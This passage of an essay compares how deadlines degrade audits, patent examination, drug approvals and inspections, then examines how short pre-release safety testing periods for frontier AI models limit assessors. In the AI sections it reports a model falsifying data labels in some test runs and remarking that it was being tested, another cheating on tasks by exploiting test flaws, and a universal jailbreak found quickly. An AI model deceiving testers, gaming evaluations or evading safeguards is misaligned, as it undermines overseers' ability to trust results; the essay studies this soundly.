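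There are two serious rival explanations. An earlier filing date hurries the company's own accountants as well as its auditors, so the accounts may have contained more errors before any auditor saw them. The SEC was also changing other rules at the same time. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act required companies to report on their internal controls, the checks they use to prevent error and fraud, and required auditors to test those controls, which gave auditors more work in fewer days.

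*Accelerated Filing Deadlines, Internal Controls, and Financial Statement Quality* addresses the second problem by counting only the period in which a misstatement first entered the accounts. A company may correct its accounts years after the mistake, and one correction may cover several years, so this method ties each misstatement more closely to the rule in force when it began. New misstatements became more likely at accelerated filers after the cut from 90 to 75 days, but not at the largest companies after either cut. They became less likely at accelerated filers once the internal-control rules took effect, so the harm from the shorter deadline seems to have been temporary.

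Studies of investors' reactions got conflicting results. The SEC had argued that faster reports would be more relevant, while opponents warned that they would be less faithful, especially at smaller companies. Doyle and Magilke (2013), in *Decision Usefulness and Accelerated Filing Deadlines*, found that the market reacted less to smaller companies' reports after the move to 75 days, with no significant change for larger ones. Alsabahi (2018), in *The “15 Days” Debate*, compared cases just on either side of a cut-off (a regression discontinuity design) and found a stronger reaction to the accelerated reports. He suggests that fewer traders inform themselves before an early report, so more of it is news to them. If he is right, share prices can move more without the audit being any better. Market reactions are therefore weaker evidence about rigour than misstatements are.

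### Clients whose own deadline did not move

The SEC's rule also affected companies it did not cover. *Unexpected Consequences* reports that companies below the size threshold, whose deadline had not changed, waited longer for their audits if their auditor had a high proportion of accelerated clients. These auditors were busy with the accelerated clients' audits.

*The Office Effects of Audit Time Pressure* examines the same shift in audit firms' local offices. Offices whose clients faced more deadline pressure had longer delays, more late filings and lower audit quality. Offices also seem to have moved staff between audits. Clients that had already been meeting the new date got their audit reports later than before, and clients that had been missing it got theirs sooner.

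These spillovers make the effect of the deadline harder to measure. A researcher who compares companies under the new rule with companies outside it assumes that the rule didn't affect the second group. If that group's audits also got slower or worse, the gap between the two groups will understate the harm.

Some experiments have also found no harm. In *Effect of Time Pressure and Professional Skepticism about the Judgment and Decision-Making*, auditors under pressure to finish sooner were more likely to perform all the audit procedures. This contradicts most of what auditors say about themselves. It fits better with the earlier finding that moderate pressure can sharpen an auditor's attention, although participants in an experiment, unlike working auditors, have no other clients to attend to.

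The effect of time pressure also depends on the task. In *Time pressure, task complexity, and audit effectiveness*, Bowrin and King (2010) had auditors do two different tasks and varied the pressure continuously, instead of comparing only "high" with "low". Effectiveness changed at a different rate in each task. They concluded that planners should not assume that a given cut in time reduces effectiveness equally throughout an audit.

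### Extra time during the pandemic

If shorter deadlines make audits worse, longer ones might make them better. The Covid-19 pandemic provided a test in 2020, when the SEC gave companies 45 extra days to file. The Journal of Accountancy reported that the relief first covered reports due between 1 March and 30 April. The SEC then extended it to reports due by 1 July.

*It's not Done until It's Done* uses audits completed before the national emergency as a control group. Its difference-in-differences method compares the change in results between the two groups, which removes any trend that affected both. Late filing became significantly more likely during the pandemic. The researchers then read the late filings by hand to identify which delays the auditor had caused. Audit quality declined only where the delay was not attributed to the auditor.

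Auditors who needed the extra days may have used them to finish properly. A company whose records were in disarray could be late and still have a poor audit, because the extra days would not fix the records. But the study found only that quality held up in the auditor-delayed group, not that it improved. The pandemic also made audits harder, and the extra time may only have made up for that.

Audit Analytics' *Impacts of COVID-19* reported that most of the companies that took the extra time were small. The largest companies had a deadline of 29 February and the relief began on 1 March, so those that missed the deadline could not use the relief. The episode therefore provides little evidence about audits of large companies, where shorter deadlines had done the least visible damage.

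### Patent examiners who lost hours

Patent offices offer a better test of the effect of time alone, because they set each examiner's hours per application and change them on known dates. A patent examiner decides whether an invention is new and non-obvious enough to deserve legal protection. In the United States, each promotion cuts an examiner's hours per application by 10 to 15 percent, and examiners at the top level get about half as long as those at the bottom.

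Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed individual examiners through a series of promotions that each cut their time per application. They compared each examiner before and after these cuts, so differences between lenient and strict examiners don't affect the result. After promotion, examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them. The additional patents were of below-average quality.

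Rushed examiners err toward granting patents because the law presumes that an application is valid. The examiner has to find and explain a reason to reject it, and one who runs out of time before finding a reason has to grant the patent. If the law presumed the opposite, the same shortage of time might lead to too many refusals.

Experience is the main rival explanation. *Frakes & Wasserman on Time-Crunched Patent Examiners* (2014), a post on the blog Written Description by a legal scholar who had been a discussant for the paper, cites earlier work by Mark Lemley and Bhaven Sampat showing that more experienced examiners grant more patents, and promoted examiners have more experience. However, experience builds gradually, while a promotion cuts hours all at once, so a change at the moment of promotion is more likely to come from the cut in hours. A promotion may also bring less supervision,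 which is harder to rule out because it would also change all at once.

Frakes and Wasserman assume that patent examiners who have enough time usually make the right decision. If those examiners had instead been inventing objections to good applications, granting more patents could be an improvement. But the extra patents were of poor quality, which supports the assumption and makes the study some of the strongest evidence that less time by itself lowers the quality of a review.

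### Drug approvals just before a deadline

Until 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could take as long as it liked to review a new drug. Congress then passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which let the agency collect fees from drug companies to pay for more staff, on the condition that it review nine out of ten drugs on time. The limit was six months for a priority drug, one that treats something no existing drug treats well, and 12 months for a standard drug, reduced to 10 months after 1997.

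A late decision did not count towards the target, however late it was. So the FDA had a strong reason to finish a review in month twelve and much less reason to hurry in month thirteen. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, tested whether approvals followed this pattern, using 1,034 new drugs that the agency had approved between 1950 and 2008. They estimated how likely a drug still under review was to win approval in each month, relative to a baseline. For standard drugs, the relative rates were:

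| Month of review | Under the 12-month deadline | Under the 10-month deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| 12 | 11.7 | 3.8 |
| 14 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

The peak in approvals moved from month twelve to month ten when Congress moved the deadline. Before there were deadlines, approvals did not cluster in either month. For priority drugs, the relative rate was 2.1 in the fourth month, 17.5 in the sixth, 11.1 in the seventh and 1.5 in the eighth. Little besides the deadline seems likely to produce these patterns, although the drop just after month ten for standard drugs is small enough to be chance.

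Work can bunch up before a deadline and still be good, since plenty of people finish good work on the last day. To find out whether last-minute approvals were worse, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn compared the later safety records of drugs approved shortly before a deadline with those of other drugs. They published the results in March 2008, and FDA officials disputed them.

Carpenter rechecked the data and posted the raw figures online with a 151-page memo. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, he admitted that his team had left out "four or five" black-box warnings, the most prominent safety warnings on a drug's label, and said that the FDA had missed many of them. The original analysis had found safety problems in 14 percent of the drugs approved near a deadline and 3 percent of the others. The revised figures were 15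 and 5 percent.

In the corrected data, drugs approved near a deadline still had three times the comparison group's rate of safety problems, down from nearly five times. Five percent of the 226 drugs in the comparison group is only about eleven, so a few missed warnings could change the ratio substantially.

The 2012 analysis covers a longer period and more kinds of safety problem. It compares drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at any other time, using 337 new drugs. Those approved just before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of later receiving a black-box warning. If 5 percent of the other drugs received a warning, about 15 percent of these would. They also had 6.92 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons, and safety alerts were more common. The odds that a company stopped selling a form of the drug were 1.54 times as high, but that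 difference could be due to chance.

One objection is that difficult drugs take longer to review. Reviewers who doubt a drug's safety may use all the time they have, and the drug would then be approved near the deadline and cause trouble later, however careful the review was. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease, the drug's priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease and the company's experience, but none of these measures a reviewer's private doubts. They also compared the drugs with ones approved at a similar point in their review before 1992, and got similar results. This comparison answers the objection better, because difficult drugs took longer then too, but a lot else about drug regulation had changed since.

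Their data from the FDA's advisory committees, which are panels of outside experts, suggest that deadlines cut into the last stages of a review, when the agency deliberates and works out how to tell doctors about the risks. The FDA may therefore not have been approving drugs it should have refused. Some of the later warnings may be ones it would have put on the label before approval if it had had another month.

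The study includes only drugs that the FDA approved, so it cannot show whether the agency rejected good drugs in a hurry. Rejecting a drug also meets the deadline, and it sends the work back to the company at little risk to the agency's reputation. The safety problems also don't prove that the deadlines were a mistake. Carpenter and colleagues note that faster decisions could still do more good than harm, since patients get useful drugs sooner.

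### Surges before holidays

A deadline can have this effect without being in a statute. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021) looked at drug approvals in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea around dates that have no legal force for drug reviews, such as the end of the month, the end of the year and major holidays. They found that 18.64 percent of all approvals came in December, compared with about 8.5 percent if approvals were spread evenly over the year.

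Drugs approved in these surges had more reports of hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths than drugs approved at other times. The link was strongest for the drugs that regulators approved fastest. Cohen and colleagues attribute this to "desk-clearing", in which officials approve more drugs and check them less to reach an internal target before the period ends.

The objection about difficult drugs is weaker here. A drug that uses up its whole review clock is probably a hard case, but hard cases are about as likely to reach their final stage in July as in December. Officials may still choose which files to clear before a holiday, but picking the easy ones should have made December's drugs safer than average, and they were less safe. Reports of harm also depend on how many people take a drug, so a surge that happened to include more widely used drugs would look more dangerous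 than it was.

### Audits that end on the last day

Hansen, Glover and Seidel also found that financial audits were of lower quality when they ended shortly before the filing deadline, on it or slightly after it than when they ended more than a week before. They measured quality by whether the company later restated its accounts and whether the SEC wrote to it with questions about its annual report. The drop in quality was smaller for the largest audit firms when they finished shortly before the deadline, but not when they finished on it or during the short extension that companies can get.

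This comparison has the same weakness as the one for drugs near their deadline, and the problem is probably worse here. A company with messy books takes longer to audit and is more likely to have to correct its accounts, even if its auditors never rush. That objection applies less to the study by Lambert and colleagues, because the SEC moved the deadline for companies with messy and tidy books alike.

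The date of a company's earnings announcement can also affect auditors' judgement, even if it doesn't reduce the time they have for the audit. Some companies announce their annual earnings before the audit is complete. If the auditor then finds an error, correcting it means contradicting a number that investors have already seen. *An Investigation of Auditors' Judgments When Companies Release Earnings Before Audit Completion* reports an experiment in which audit partners and senior managers were less likely to recommend a correction when the company had already announced its earnings.

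The effect disappeared when the company's audit committee, the directors who oversee the audit, took an active part in accounting questions and kept in touch with the auditors. The experiment suggests that some of the harm blamed on a lack of time may come from public commitment to a result. More days would do little to reduce that harm if the company had already announced the result.

### Overbooked and tired reviewers

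López and Peters asked whether audits of companies with a December year-end, which fall in the auditors' busy season, are worse than others. According to López's abstract, their sample had 8,384 observations from 2006 to 2009, each covering one company for one year.

López and Peters used two indirect signs of audit quality. The first was the size of a company's abnormal accruals. Accruals are income and costs that a company records before any money changes hands, and they leave room for judgement. They are "abnormal" if they are larger or smaller than a statistical model predicts for a company of that kind. The second sign was whether a company met or just beat an earnings target, since a company that keeps doing so may be adjusting its figures. Companies audited in the busy season had larger abnormal accruals and were more likely to meet or beat certain targets. Both differences were greater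 when more of the auditor's clients shared the same year-end.

However, companies with a December year-end may differ from the rest in other ways. A retailer, for instance, may prefer to close its books after the holiday sales. One way to avoid this problem is to compare the same company before and after it changes its year-end. *The effect of changing fiscal year-ends on audit fees and audit quality* does this and finds no difference in audit quality after the change. Companies that moved to a quieter period paid lower fees, and their audits took less effort. The result on quality doesn't fit well with the theory that the busy season makes audits worse. But few auditors may get much relief when one client moves, since their other clients keep the same year-ends.

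The effect may also depend on the auditor and the client. *Workload Leverage and the Effect on Audit Quality* (Westfall, Harris and Williams, 2018) studied local audit offices from 2004 to 2015 and found that the link between workload and audit quality varied with the size of the audit firm and the type of client.

Public data show how many clients an audit office has but not how hard its staff are working, so Brant Christensen, Nathan Newton and Mike Wilkins used internal records from one of the largest global audit firms. Florida State University's *Managing employee turnover and workload at auditing firms key to maintaining quality*, a summary of their work, reports that accuracy suffered when teams had high turnover, long hours, and junior staff with too many clients. Comparing teams within one firm rules out differences between firms as an explanation, but differences between clients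 could still explain the result, because a client in trouble takes more hours and may also drive staff away.

One study links long working hours to lower audit quality, while auditors elsewhere blame budgets that allow too few hours. Both can be true, because a 400-hour audit can have enough hours in total and still go badly if two exhausted people work most of them.

Food inspection shows the effect of a long day more directly, because an inspector makes several similar visits and records the number of violations at each. Ibanez and Toffel, in *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, analysed thousands of food-safety inspections, including 5,328 that were the inspector's first of the day and 3,618 that were the second. According to The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants*, the number of violations an inspector cited fell by 3.2 percent with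 each further inspection in the day. If that rate held all day, the fourth restaurant would receive about 9 percent fewer citations than if it had been inspected first.

Inspections that were likely to run past the end of the shift had 5.1 percent fewer citations. Tiredness may explain some of the difference, but inspectors may also have wanted to go home, which would make the end of the shift a kind of deadline. The difference could also reflect the order of visits, if inspectors tended to leave cleaner restaurants until the afternoon.

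*How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* also reports that inspectors cited more violations if the place they had visited just before was in worse shape than usual or getting worse. This would be hard to explain by afternoon restaurants being cleaner. Two equally clean kitchens could therefore get different reports because of what the inspector had seen at the previous stop.

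## How much time AI assessors have had

Drug reviewers and auditors have public deadlines, so researchers can compare reviews that had more time with reviews that had less. AI assessors' deadlines are mostly private. Developers sometimes state in the system card how long an assessor worked, and assessors sometimes state it themselves, but often neither does. The published figures also measure different things, such as calendar days of access or working days of testing.

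### Disclosed testing periods

miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, gathered most of the known figures by quoting system cards and METR's reports. The list needs some caution. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, did the research, miclchen spot-checked and corrected it, and miclchen advises anyone who needs verified information to go back to the originals. It runs from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

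The figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes from *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The rows after GPT-5.5 come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, and Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026), a news article that cites the Financial Times. The table has no rows for Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, which does not mean that their developers disclosed nothing.

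| Release | Developer and model | Assessor | Time | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mar 2023 | OpenAI, GPT-4 | Outside experts | Not stated | Recruiting began about 7 months before release |
| Feb 2024 | Google, Gemini 1.5 Pro | External testing groups | "A number of weeks" | Access |
| May 2024 | OpenAI, GPT-4o | Outside red teamers | About 2.5 months | Calendar time before release, inferred from dates |
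| Sept 2024 | OpenAI, o1-mini | METR | 12 days | Calendar days from access to end of testing |
| Sept 2024 | OpenAI, o1-preview | METR | 6 days | Calendar days from access to end of testing |
| Feb 2025 | Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | METR | About 1 week | Active work |
| Feb 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-4.5 | METR | 7 days | Access to an earlier checkpoint |
| Apr 2025 | OpenAI, o3 and o4-mini | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or 3 weeks (METR) | Active work |
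| Aug 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-5 | METR | 3 weeks | Active work |
| Sept 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | AI Security Institute | Under 1 week | Time to evaluate |
| Sept 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Apollo Research | Under 1 week | Time to evaluate |
| Nov 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | 2 weeks | Active work |
| Nov 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 | AI Security Institute | 8 days | Testing, apparently calendar days |
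| Nov 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 | CAISI | 1 week | Window with at least 2–3 days of red teaming |
| Feb 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | AI Security Institute | 3 days | Working days |
| Feb 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI | 1 week | Window |
| Feb 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research | Not stated | First checkpoint came 12 days before release |
| Apr 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | 8 days | Calendar days of testing |
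| 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | METR | Not stated | – |
| 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 | AI Security Institute | None | Anthropic declined testing before release |
| Sept 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Apollo Research | 3 days | Testing period |
| Sept 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | AI Security Institute, SecureBio, Irregular | Not stated | – |

The table lists fifteen stated periods since September 2024 in which a named assessor tested a model before release. Eleven lasted eight days or less. The longest was METR's three weeks with GPT-5, which is less than the 20 business days that the European Union's code of practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations.

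### Access and working time

How long METR had to assess GPT-5 depends on the end date used. METR received its first checkpoint on Thursday 10 July 2025 and gave OpenAI preliminary results 22 days later, on Friday 1 August. That period included 17 weekdays, counting the first and last days. OpenAI released the model on 7 August, 28 days after METR first had access, but work done in the last six days came too late to inform the preliminary results.

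METR described two weeks of work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but it reported preliminary findings only ten days after receiving its first checkpoint, so it presumably kept testing afterward. OpenAI may therefore have had less evidence when it made its decision than readers of METR's final report would assume.

Weekends account for some of the apparent differences between rows. The AI Security Institute began testing Claude Opus 4.5 on a Thursday, so eight consecutive days would have included six weekdays. It had three working days for Claude Opus 4.6. Measured in working days, its testing time fell by about half between the two models, a smaller drop than the raw figures of eight days and three.

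The model may also change during the testing period. Apollo received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another two days later. SecureBio tested two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 in its eight days. When a new version arrives, the assessor has to repeat some tests or assume that the old results still apply. That assumption can be wrong. *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* reports that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model unusually good at hacking, differed substantially in ability from the early version that the AI Security Institute first reviewed. An assessor may learn less about the released model from a week with an early version than from two days with the final one.

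The amount of testing that fits into a day varies too. Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra, and on two of them it could run tests in large numbers and read the model's reasoning. One of its tests was a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, which it ran 30,000 times in different forms. In the 10,000 runs of the basic form, Astra falsified data labels 17 times, or 0.17 percent. If Apollo had managed only 100 runs, and each run had the same chance of a falsification, it would have had about a 16 percent chance of seeing even one:

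1 − (1 − 0.0017)^100 ≈ 0.16

An assessor with a month and a tight usage cap could have missed behaviour that Apollo found in three days. But Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour it found to be substantial evidence about the model either way, citing the limited testing period and the model's frequent remarks that it was being tested. High capacity lets a team repeat a test many times, but the team still has to interpret the results.

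Skilled people can also find a serious flaw quickly. The AI Security Institute needed six hours of expert red teaming to find a universal jailbreak, a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards that works across many kinds of request. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but that the institute could not properly test whether the final safeguards worked. Assessors need access after a fix to confirm that it works, no matter how much time they had before.

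### The Financial Times report of April 2025

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. Its eight sources were OpenAI staff or outside testers, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. One current tester called the change reckless and thought OpenAI should be getting more cautious.

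The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that testers had only days to examine o3. OpenAI had promised specialised tests for misuse, such as training a model further on custom data to see whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, but the Financial Times found that it had done this only with older, less capable models. A former technical employee also objected that OpenAI tested checkpoints that it then continued to develop.

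OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the finished models. It pointed out that no standard requires further training as part of a test, and said that it followed best practice and published its methods. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, thought the company had balanced speed and thoroughness well.

Automation is a reasonable answer for tests that software can run and grade. It helps less with expert red teaming, or with reading a model's transcripts to find out why it failed. The strength of the reply about checkpoints depends on how much the model changed afterwards, which OpenAI was much better placed to know than its testers.

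The comparison with GPT-4 is weaker than it sounds, because the six months may cover OpenAI's whole programme, including its own tests, rather than the time one assessor had. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 and released GPT-4 in March 2023, but miclchen found no statement of how long any of them had access. People were also still working out how to test such a model, whereas later assessors could reuse existing tests.

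However, some evidence suggests that the longer period was useful. TechBriefly reports that testers discovered some of GPT-4's concerning capabilities only after two months. A team with a week might have had better tools but could not have made a discovery that took that long.

The report also does not describe every assessor's experience with o3. OpenAI said METR's work on o3 and o4-mini took 15 days, and METR said it took three weeks. Either is longer than METR had for any earlier model in the table. Yet METR wrote that it had done the evaluation "in a relatively short time", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR had given the models only simple software for carrying out tasks, and it expected more elicitation to produce higher scores.

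Testing was sometimes rushed before 2025 too. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* mentions an earlier report that OpenAI had rushed the safety testing of GPT-4o in 2024. Outside red teamers had access to versions of that model from early March, ten weeks before its release. Both accounts could be true if the red teamers spent most of those weeks on versions that OpenAI later changed. Their access also continued until late June, more than a month after the public release, so not all of their work could have informed the release decision.

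### What testers have said since

In July 2026, testers told Axios that they were getting days instead of weeks, and the complaint was no longer only about OpenAI. The work had also grown. The newest models scored so highly on routine hacking tests that assessors needed harder ones, which take more computing power to run. Chris Canal, who runs EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a "hard mode" version of a well-known hacking test, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, his team would have to buy information about such flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. A test with twenty of them would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran it. An assessor given the same amount of time as a year earlier may therefore finish a smaller share of the required work.

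Axios did not name the testers who had lost time or say how many there were, so readers cannot tell from its report how common the problem was. Charnock and colleagues had similarly concluded in January, from published reports, that assessors continued to get "days rather than weeks", although they noted that some recent evaluations had been longer.

Testers have an interest in asking for more time and developers have an interest in describing the time as sufficient, so a developer's admission that time was short is stronger evidence than a tester's complaint. Anthropic's system card, as quoted by miclchen, said the AI Security Institute's and Apollo's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 came at "fairly short notice" with a "very rapid turnaround". The next year, Apollo made clear that it considered the schedule too short when it declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

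### Whether the periods have become shorter

The figures show that testing periods are short. Testers say the periods have also been shrinking steadily, and some of the figures support this, but there isn't enough evidence to establish it.

The best comparison keeps the same assessor and the same developer, since different assessors need different amounts of time. METR's periods with OpenAI rose over the year from September 2024:

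- 6 and 12 days for the two o1 models
- 7 days for GPT-4.5
- 15 days or three weeks for o3 and o4-mini
- three weeks for GPT-5

The longest assessment period came four months after the Financial Times report. The next, for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, was two weeks. By contrast, the AI Security Institute's time with Anthropic's models fell from eight days for Claude Opus 4.5 to three working days for Opus 4.6, and it did not test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. CAISI had a week with both Opus models.

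All four of the periods stated for 2026 are eight days or shorter, whereas three of the nine stated for 2025 were two weeks or longer. It is unclear whether this is a real decline, because all three longer periods were METR's work for OpenAI, and METR's 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol lists the model versions and documents METR received but not the number of days it had. If METR had three weeks again, 2026 looks much like 2025, but if it had only one week, the decline is real and larger than the table shows.

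Missing figures could bias the record in either direction. Developers have a reason to advertise long assessment periods, such as a month, and assessors have a reason to mention short ones, such as three days, as a limit on their findings, so periods in between may be the least likely to appear. OpenAI lists Irregular, CAISI, the AI Security Institute and Apollo among the outside assessors of GPT-5.5, but miclchen's list includes an assessment period only for SecureBio. The list has one vague entry for Google, from 2024, and none for other developers.

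The only assessment period stated for GPT-6 Astra is Apollo's three days, which could be a misleading guide to how long other assessors had. The AI Security Institute built a new test for the model, based on attacks that models had recently made on real software projects. SecureBio examined four versions, two of them with safeguards. These teams may have had more time than Apollo, or they may have prepared their tests beforehand and divided the work among more people, but OpenAI does not say which.

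Some shortening would also be reasonable. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was a revision within the GPT-5 series, so METR could build on what it had learned three months earlier. Developers now release such revisions often. Anthropic published a *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, another for Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 June, and a third for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. It judged that neither of the later two releases advanced the limits of what its models could do. A team that spent four weeks on each release in turn would have needed twelve weeks to assess models that came out within six and a half.

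A short check of a small update makes sense if someone has examined the earlier model thoroughly. But if every release counts as a small update, the changes can add up without any version getting a long examination. This reasoning also doesn't explain the length of Apollo's testing period for GPT-6 Astra, the first model OpenAI placed in its highest risk category for hacking. Apollo was studying deception and sabotage rather than hacking, but a large jump in ability gives an assessor less reason to rely on earlier results of any kind.

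The older and later figures mostly describe different kinds of outside testing, so a fall from ten weeks to one does not mean that any assessor lost nine weeks. The months that outside experts had with GPT-4 and GPT-4o came from broad programmes in which many individuals tried out successive versions. The later figures mostly describe one organisation running its own planned tests.

### Voluntary access and short periods

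Lawrence Chan attributed the short periods to the fact that developers give access voluntarily, and the burdens on a developer help explain why it might offer few days. According to Charnock and colleagues, longer evaluations take up the time of employees who oversee them and can interfere with the release schedule. Deeper access also carries a risk of leaks. The developer bears these burdens, while much of the benefit goes to the public and to governments, who can have more confidence in the results.

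An assessor that is offered too little time can refuse, but then it learns nothing and the developer can still release the model. Even a government body is not guaranteed a role. According to Ticong, people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Anthropic's decision on Claude Mythos 5.1 had caused concern within the British government and the AI Security Institute. The institute had worked with Anthropic before. Anthropic did publish findings from outside testing by METR in the system card for Mythos 5.1 and its sister model, so it had chosen among assessors rather than excluding them all.

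An assessor still depends on the developer after testing ends. METR disclosed that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol that relied on non-public information. METR said that OpenAI's review had not changed METR's conclusions or tone, and it warned readers not to treat the work as formal oversight that the public could rely on. An assessor in this position can publicly complain about a short testing period, but it has to consider how the complaint will affect its next testing period.

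Voluntary access cannot fully explain why some assessments are short, because METR's three weeks of access to GPT-5 were also voluntary. Developers have reasons to allow more time, since a longer evaluation may correct a false alarm or catch a problem that would embarrass them later. Making assessments compulsory would not guarantee more time, since the SEC shortened the deadlines for audits of listed companies even though those audits are compulsory.

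Competition gives developers a reason to keep assessment periods short even when they value the findings, because a developer that waits an extra two weeks loses that time to its rivals unless they wait too. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the press in 2025 that no law required the companies to tell the public what their models could do. "And they're all in a rush," he said, as quoted in City AM.

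Yet developers do sometimes slow down to improve security. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI temporarily slowed Astra's development to strengthen its protections. In August 2026, OpenAI also announced a two-week pause in one stage of training for the latest models it intended to release, while it made its research systems more secure. OpenAI could accept a delay of weeks for security work it judged necessary, whereas Apollo had three days in total to test Astra.

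## What a short testing period leaves undone

An assessor with one week instead of three to test an AI model still has to connect to it, run the main tests and send the developer some findings before the release. Most of the lost time would have gone to finding out, between those steps, whether a low score reflects the model or a fault in the test.

### From first access to written findings

METR's assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is a good case to follow because METR published a dated log of it in November 2025. METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in 50% of attempts, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. For this model it was 2 hours 42 minutes.

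METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November and access to the model's written reasoning a day later. It also sent OpenAI a list of questions, including whether training had given the model any incentive to hide its reasoning.

METR then had to adapt its tests. A model attempts METR's tasks through a scaffold, software that gives it tools and lets it work in steps. OpenAI's interface made the scaffold use more tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) for each action. METR therefore allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest limit so far.

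Elicitation can take much longer because it is iterative. Under METR's (2024) guidelines, the assessor runs the model on practice tasks, finds out why it failed, fixes what it can and runs the model again. Some failures are spurious, such as when the scaffold cuts off part of the instructions or the model submits an unchecked answer with most of its budget left. Others look real, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult concept. Before the actual tests, the assessor should remove every spurious failure and try to fix either all the main causes of failure or the five most important. After the tests, it should read every attempt that fell short of full marks and write down why. METR described these guidelines as informed guesses and had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way.

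Software can run and score the attempts, but people still have to look for problems that can't be found from the scores alone. METR had another AI model search 385 of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's attempts for cheating, such as exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. It flagged 27, and METR's staff judged that 14 were real cheating. Counting those 14 as failures cut the time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes. Staff also read many failed attempts by an earlier checkpoint and found seven faulty tasks. Leaving those tasks out raised the time horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes.

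Sometimes an assessor has to start again partway through. On 12 November METR learned that a bug might have affected the checkpoint it was testing, and that it should ideally repeat its tests. It sent OpenAI a draft report two days later. Everything in the published report comes from after the warning, except results that clearly refer to an early checkpoint. With only a week for testing, METR would have finished the day before the warning arrived.

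The assessor also has to wait for the developer. OpenAI took five days to answer the most important of METR's questions. METR could not have shortened that wait or OpenAI's review of the report by working faster.

### What assessors cut first

Assessors can do some of this work before the testing period starts. The AI Security Institute designs and reviews its experiments, and even drafts its report of the results, before it connects to the model. This leaves more time for quality checks. But the institute cannot choose its final prompts and tool settings in advance, because the best ones depend on the model.

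Elicitation has to happen during the testing period, but it is easy to cut because a test with little elicitation still produces a score. Readers cannot tell from that score how well the model would have done with a better scaffold. METR's tests of o3 with only simple scaffolds had this weakness.

A short testing period also leaves less time to read the model's reasoning closely. METR examined GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's written reasoning in only 81 attempts and hoped to cover all its main tests in future. It also compared its usual scaffold with two others, but on a different set of tasks, so the comparison was rough. METR blamed its infrastructure for this limitation, so a longer testing period might not have removed it.

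A short testing period may rule out the slowest methods entirely. O'Brien points out in *Evaluation Awareness* that studies with human volunteers are hard to fit in before a release. Red teaming is quicker, but the AI Security Institute usually tries each scenario only once.

Charnock and colleagues similarly write that assessors with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new tests, adapt old ones, build their own scaffolds or repeat failed runs. They conclude that short assessments often find only obvious problems. They base this on earlier reports. Testing the same model on schedules of different lengths would give better evidence, but they did not do this.

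### Why short tests mostly miss dangers

A capability test gives a lower bound on what a model can do. A model that breaks into a test computer once without cheating has the ability to do so, but if it fails fifty times, it may lack the ability, or the assessor may have given it the wrong tools, a poor prompt or too few tokens. A shorter testing period gives the model fewer chances to succeed and the assessor fewer chances to fix spurious failures, so the errors it causes are mostly false negatives.

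METR ran into this problem with o1-preview and o1-mini in 2024. The two models did not outperform the best public model it had already tested, but METR could not confidently estimate the upper limit of their abilities.

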